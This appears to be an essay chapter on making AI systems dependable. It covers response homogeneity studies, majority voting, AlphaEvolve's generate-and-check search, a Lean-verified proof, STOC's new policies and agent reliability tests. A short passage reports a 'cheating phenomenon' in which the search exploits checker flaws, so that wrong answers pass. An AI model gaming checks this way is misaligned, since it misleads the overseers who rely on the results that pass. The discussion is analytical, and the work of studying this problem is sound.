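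*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of sameness in model responses, covers more than 70 models. The researchers collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. To measure similarity, they converted each response into a list of numbers representing its content and compared the lists, with a score of 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training, and they say that the causes of the similarity between models remain unclear.

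It is also unclear how high a similarity of 0.8 is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, because answers to the same request, such as two metaphors about time, share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither study measured how similar people's answers would be, and many people might also compare time to a river.

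Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors directly, in 750 responses from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. To describe the spread, they used the effective number of ideas,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. Five equally common ideas give 5, and one dominant idea with a few rare ones gives a number close to 1. The result was 6.2 for all responses, but many of these offered a menu of several metaphors. For the 617 that committed to one, it was 1.9. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so it made a flattering example for the original study. Their criticism weakens the case for a general hivemind, but it leaves these models with a strong habit of reaching for the river.

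### Variety as something to specify

On some tasks, a dependable model has to vary its answers. In rock paper scissors, it should play each move a third of the time, so a model that nearly always plays rock is failing at the task. West and Potts describe tasks like these as ones that "explicitly require a distribution of answers", and by that standard the base model was more dependable than the models trained to be dependable. The design critics could argue that because this training reduced variety, anyone who wants variety should stop presuming dependability, but variety is not a kind of unreliability.

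Engineers can test for this kind of correct service, though they have to look at many outputs together. Suppose a developer asks a model for 1,100 random numbers from 0 to 10, so that each should come up about 100 times. The usual test adds up

(observed − expected)² / expected

over the eleven numbers. A truly random source gives a total above 18.3 only 5% of the time. If the model answers 7 on 400 occasions and every other number on 70, the total is 900 + 10 × 9 = 990, and it fails badly.

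Nobody can list the right answers for metaphors, but a developer could still require that no single comparison appear in more than a fifth of 1,000 responses and that readers find 95% of them apt. A system that met both conditions would be varied and dependable, much as *Poison* needed a blur that stayed within limits. Checking drafts before anyone sees them could help keep the comparisons apt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety, so developers may not always need to retrain the model to make its responses more varied.

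Robustness and truthfulness still involve trade-offs when variety is distinguished from unreliability. A lender that ignores easily faked phone data gives up predictive information, and an assistant that abstains gives up some correct answers. Neither loss gives the design critics much support, because being easy to trick or stating guessed birthdays as fact doesn't make a model more open to interpretation.

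Some loss of variety also remains. People use the same model for questions with one right answer, such as the name of a capital city, and for requests with many good answers, such as a metaphor. In West and Potts's tests, models with better scores on a popular leaderboard tended to do worse on tasks that required unpredictability, and no one yet knows whether training can avoid this. Adding variety to a model's specification doesn't help much if meeting that requirement makes the model worse at facts.

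Sameness is also hard to notice from individual answers. Each person who asks for a metaphor and gets a river may be satisfied with it. The loss of variety appears only when millions of people rely on a few models and their speeches and essays start to resemble each other. A developer that judges dependability one answer at a time will miss this loss.

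## Building dependable systems from undependable parts

Making a single model robust, truthful and consistent involves trade-offs. But a lender or an airline rarely uses a model by itself, and the people and programs around it can catch some of its mistakes before anyone is harmed. Dependability therefore matters most in the system as a whole, and a designer may be able to tolerate an erratic model within it.

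### Three computers and a vote

Engineers have long made dependable machines from parts that fail. Suppose a computer gets 1 calculation in 100 wrong. An engineer runs the same calculation on three such computers and adds a simple circuit that takes the majority answer. If p is each computer's chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail together is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003.

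The trio fails about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 100 times for one computer.

This works only if the circuit is more dependable than the computers it checks and the computers fail for different reasons. If a tenth of each computer's failures come from a design flaw that all three share, the trio will fail at least 10 times in 10,000, and adding more computers with the same flaw won't lower that minimum. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up because its main and backup guidance units ran the same software and failed in the same way almost at once.

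Voting among language models doesn't correct errors that the answers share. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it every time it is asked, and models from different companies often give similar answers. A vote also fails on hard problems, where most attempts are wrong.

### Generating and checking

Generate-and-check can work even when nearly every attempt is wrong. One part of the system proposes answers, and a separate checker tests each one and rejects those that fail. The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to recognise.

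Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system of this kind, which pairs language models with automated evaluators. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. As an illustration, they describe the task of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible, without ever linking three points in a triangle or four in a loop. AlphaEvolve would approach it like this:

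1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a fixed piece of code that scores proposals. Here it would count the links and deduct points for triangles and four-point loops.
2. A language model writes altered versions of the program.
3. The system runs each version, and the evaluator scores the network that comes out.
4. The system keeps the better programs and gives some of them to the language model as the basis for the next round.

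For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues had the programs search for an answer instead of constructing one directly. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best network so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model could then lead to millions of trials that each took little compute.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems it was tested on, beat it on several, and fell short on others. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026, algorithms the system had optimised were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

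The language model in such a system doesn't have to be dependable, and some unpredictability helps. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars altogether. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. But some runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that also used cheap ones occasionally, perhaps because the weaker model's ideas, though usually worse, added variety.

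The design critics wanted to use a model's unpredictability, and filtering its output through an evaluator is a way to do that when the output has to be right. AlphaEvolve's users see only the output that passed the evaluator, not the strange output that gallery visitors see.

### How good the checker has to be

Let s be the chance that one attempt is right. If the attempts are independent and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

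1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 1% and 500 attempts, this is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

A model that is wrong 99% of the time can be part of a system that finds a right answer 99.3% of the time. The rest of the time, the system finds no answer, which is usually less harmful than a wrong one.

The calculation assumes that the model has some chance of solving every problem. If a model always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the other 99, its average success rate is also 1%, but 500 attempts are no better than one.

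A small flaw in the checker does much more damage. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f).

If s and f are both 1%, this comes to 0.0099 / 0.0199, or about a half. In 500 attempts, the model produces about 5 right answers and 495 wrong ones, and about 5 of the wrong ones get through. More attempts don't lower this fraction, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

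| Attempts that are right | Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |

The checker's error rate has to be small compared with the model's success rate, so a mediocre checker is good enough for a model that is usually right but not for one that rarely succeeds.

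A system that keeps whatever scores well will tend to find the checker's flaws, so the wrong answers that get through aren't a random sample. Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen and called it a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a checker may test whether a function is positive at a finite number of points. A function that is negative only between those points will pass, and running the same checker again would not catch it.

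A good evaluator also has to guide the search. In Georgiev and colleagues' work on arranging cylinders so that they all touch, scoring the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the touching pairs, because arrangements closer to a solution then scored higher.

Writing the checker can therefore be a large part of the work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Most of the 67 problems Georgiev and colleagues used came from the mathematical literature and already had a number to maximise or minimise, which may explain some of the difference.

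### A proof that a computer checked

Mathematics has the best checkers. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the 3-SAT problem. The problem is to decide whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, was that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

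The AI found an algorithm that, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes roughly 2 to the power of

n × log log n / √(log n),

give or take a constant factor in the exponent. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction that multiplies n is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, a half when n is 2²⁵⁶ and a sixteenth when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It shrinks very slowly, but it eventually drops below any c, so the hypothesis is false.

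OpenAI published the result with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step against the rules of logic. If any step fails, Lean rejects the whole proof. The AI that wrote the proof was far from dependable. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that it solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried from a large set of open problems for which OpenAI had released results earlier that month. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on that failure rate or on how the model came up with the proof.

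Trust in the proof depends on the checker, because the model's record was too poor for a reliabilist to appeal to. Lean's core is small enough for experts to read, and people have written independent programs to recheck its results. So the system contains a part that is both dependable and explainable, even though the model is neither.

People still have to check that the formal theorem says what was intended. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but if that statement defined 3-SAT wrongly, a correct proof of it could be irrelevant. Dependability engineers worried about this kind of specification fault in 2004. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

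Szeider also worked out how large an input must be before the algorithm is faster than trying every setting. Even the better of its two versions is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The theorem is important, but the algorithm is impractical for tasks such as scheduling deliveries.

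### Papers that their authors don't understand

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. He began presenting it to his adviser, Michael Sipser, who stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. Fortnow had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

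AI lets people publish a proof without reading it closely. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, changed its rules for 2027 because of this. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, its area or why anyone cares about it. The organisers feared talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their papers.

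STOC limited each author to five submissions and made the submissions public, with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

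This demands an explanation from people instead of from the model. It also demands more than correctness, since a true theorem with a bad video can fail. A conference has purposes other than collecting truths. Fortnow could tell people that the new algorithm does nothing for the travelling-salesman problem, because he knows that translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this. People who understand a proof can also simplify it, as two researchers did with this one within days, and can see what to try next.

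The reliabilists' argument overlooks this value of understanding. A checker can verify proofs almost perfectly, but mathematicians still want to know why a theorem is true. OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

The organisers admit that the rules are experiments, and the videos may not help, since an author could rehearse a talk with a language model until it sounded convincing. Submissions have also risen despite the limit of five papers. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but its public list shows 1,665. The committee still has to decide which theorems matter, even though a computer can check whether they are true.

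Hiring committees have the same problem. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who recommend considering at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and testing more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them.

### When nobody can check cheaply

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack evaluators that are easy to run and give clear results with little noise. Lending lacks them too. A network could generate 500 assessments of one applicant, but the lender would have no quick way to tell which was right.

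Without a checker, errors compound. Suppose an AI agent arranges a business trip in 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole trip is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If step 12 picks the wrong date, the other 99 steps can go perfectly and the traveller will still miss the meeting. Now suppose a program checks each step, catches 90% of the errors and makes the agent redo those steps. About one step in 1,000 still goes wrong, and the chance of a correct trip rises to

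0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

This checker misses one error in ten, but it helps here because the agent is right most of the time, as in the last row of the table above. It would be useless for a model that is right 1% of the time.

Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. They sometimes notice their own mistakes, and errors may cluster in a few difficult jobs, which would leave more jobs error-free than the formula predicts. Finding out how agents behave requires running them repeatedly.

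In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agent's tools fail.

They measured consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent has probability p of completing a task, its consistency on that task is

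(2p − 1)².

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents might each complete 60 out of 100 tasks on average. One always completes the same 60, so its consistency is 1, and a company can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has a 60% chance of completing each task, so its consistency is only 0.04.

With a good checker, the inconsistent agent may be better. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A programmer who can test each attempt therefore gets a working program almost every time. But if an airline uses the agent to handle the same request from five customers, with one attempt for each, the chance that it handles all five correctly is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

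Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in capability. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Agents that could complete a task often failed on some attempts. Most coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely on average. On the general tasks, though, they had not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, which a company needs to know if it wants to send doubtful cases to a person.

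The airline test also shows how hard it is to build a checker. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop 24 of the original 50 tasks because they contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. The agents' confidence then looked better justified, because the faulty keys had marked some correct work as wrong.

Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for judging a whole industry, and companies have released stronger models since. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set-up for each test, so better surrounding software might make agents built on the same models more reliable. That would support the idea that dependability is a property of the whole system, but somebody would have to build and test the software first.

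### Who pays for the mistakes

When a company puts an agent in front of customers without a checker, the customers have to catch its mistakes themselves. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, he could apply for a refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

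He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that he should have checked its answer elsewhere. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages.

The ruling made the airline pay for a mistake it could have prevented by having the chatbot quote the policy it had on file. The customer had no reason to suspect that one part of the website contradicted another, but he still had to bring a case to get his money. Most people who lose a few hundred dollars this way probably won't bring one, so the company saves the price of a checker and its customers bear much of the loss.

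Average accuracy also doesn't show how bad the worst mistakes are. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. In the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The newest models had fewer violations of all kinds, and severe ones were rare, but exposing one customer record can do more harm than misfiling many requests.

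### Useful products from moderately accurate models

Some products need neither an accurate model nor an automatic checker. In *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) collected 40 AI features already in common use. They concluded that designers should look for ideas that are valuable even with moderate performance.

A simple calculation shows what makes a task tolerant of errors. If a right output saves an amount b and a wrong one costs an amount k, a model is worth using when its accuracy is above

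k / (k + b).

Suppose an email program suggests replies. A good suggestion saves the writer 20 seconds, and a bad one takes 2 seconds to read and ignore. The suggestions save time overall if more than 2/22 of them, or about 9%, are good. Now suppose the program answers the same emails by sending the replies itself. A good reply still saves 20 seconds, but a bad one takes ten minutes to apologize for, so more than 600/620 of the replies, or about 97%, have to be good.

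The difference comes from what happens after an error. In the first version, someone sees the reply before it takes effect, can tell at a glance if it's wrong, and loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish assistants, whose work a person approves, from agents that act alone. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable on its own. They also think programming assistants became popular despite their mistakes because people review the output.

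The calculation leaves out who benefits and who is harmed. A lender that refuses applicants automatically saves its officers' time, while the people it wrongly refuses miss out on a house or a car. If k includes only the lender's losses, a model can look accurate enough when it isn't.

Human review can also be a poor check. In one case, radiologists accepted nearly half of an AI's wrong predictions about chest X-rays. If reviewers accept half the mistakes of an agent that is right 90% of the time, about 5% of the work they approve is wrong. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A company could test its reviewers in the same way by adding known errors to an agent's drafts. If the reviewers missed half of them, the company should hold the agent to nearly the same standard as one that acts without review.
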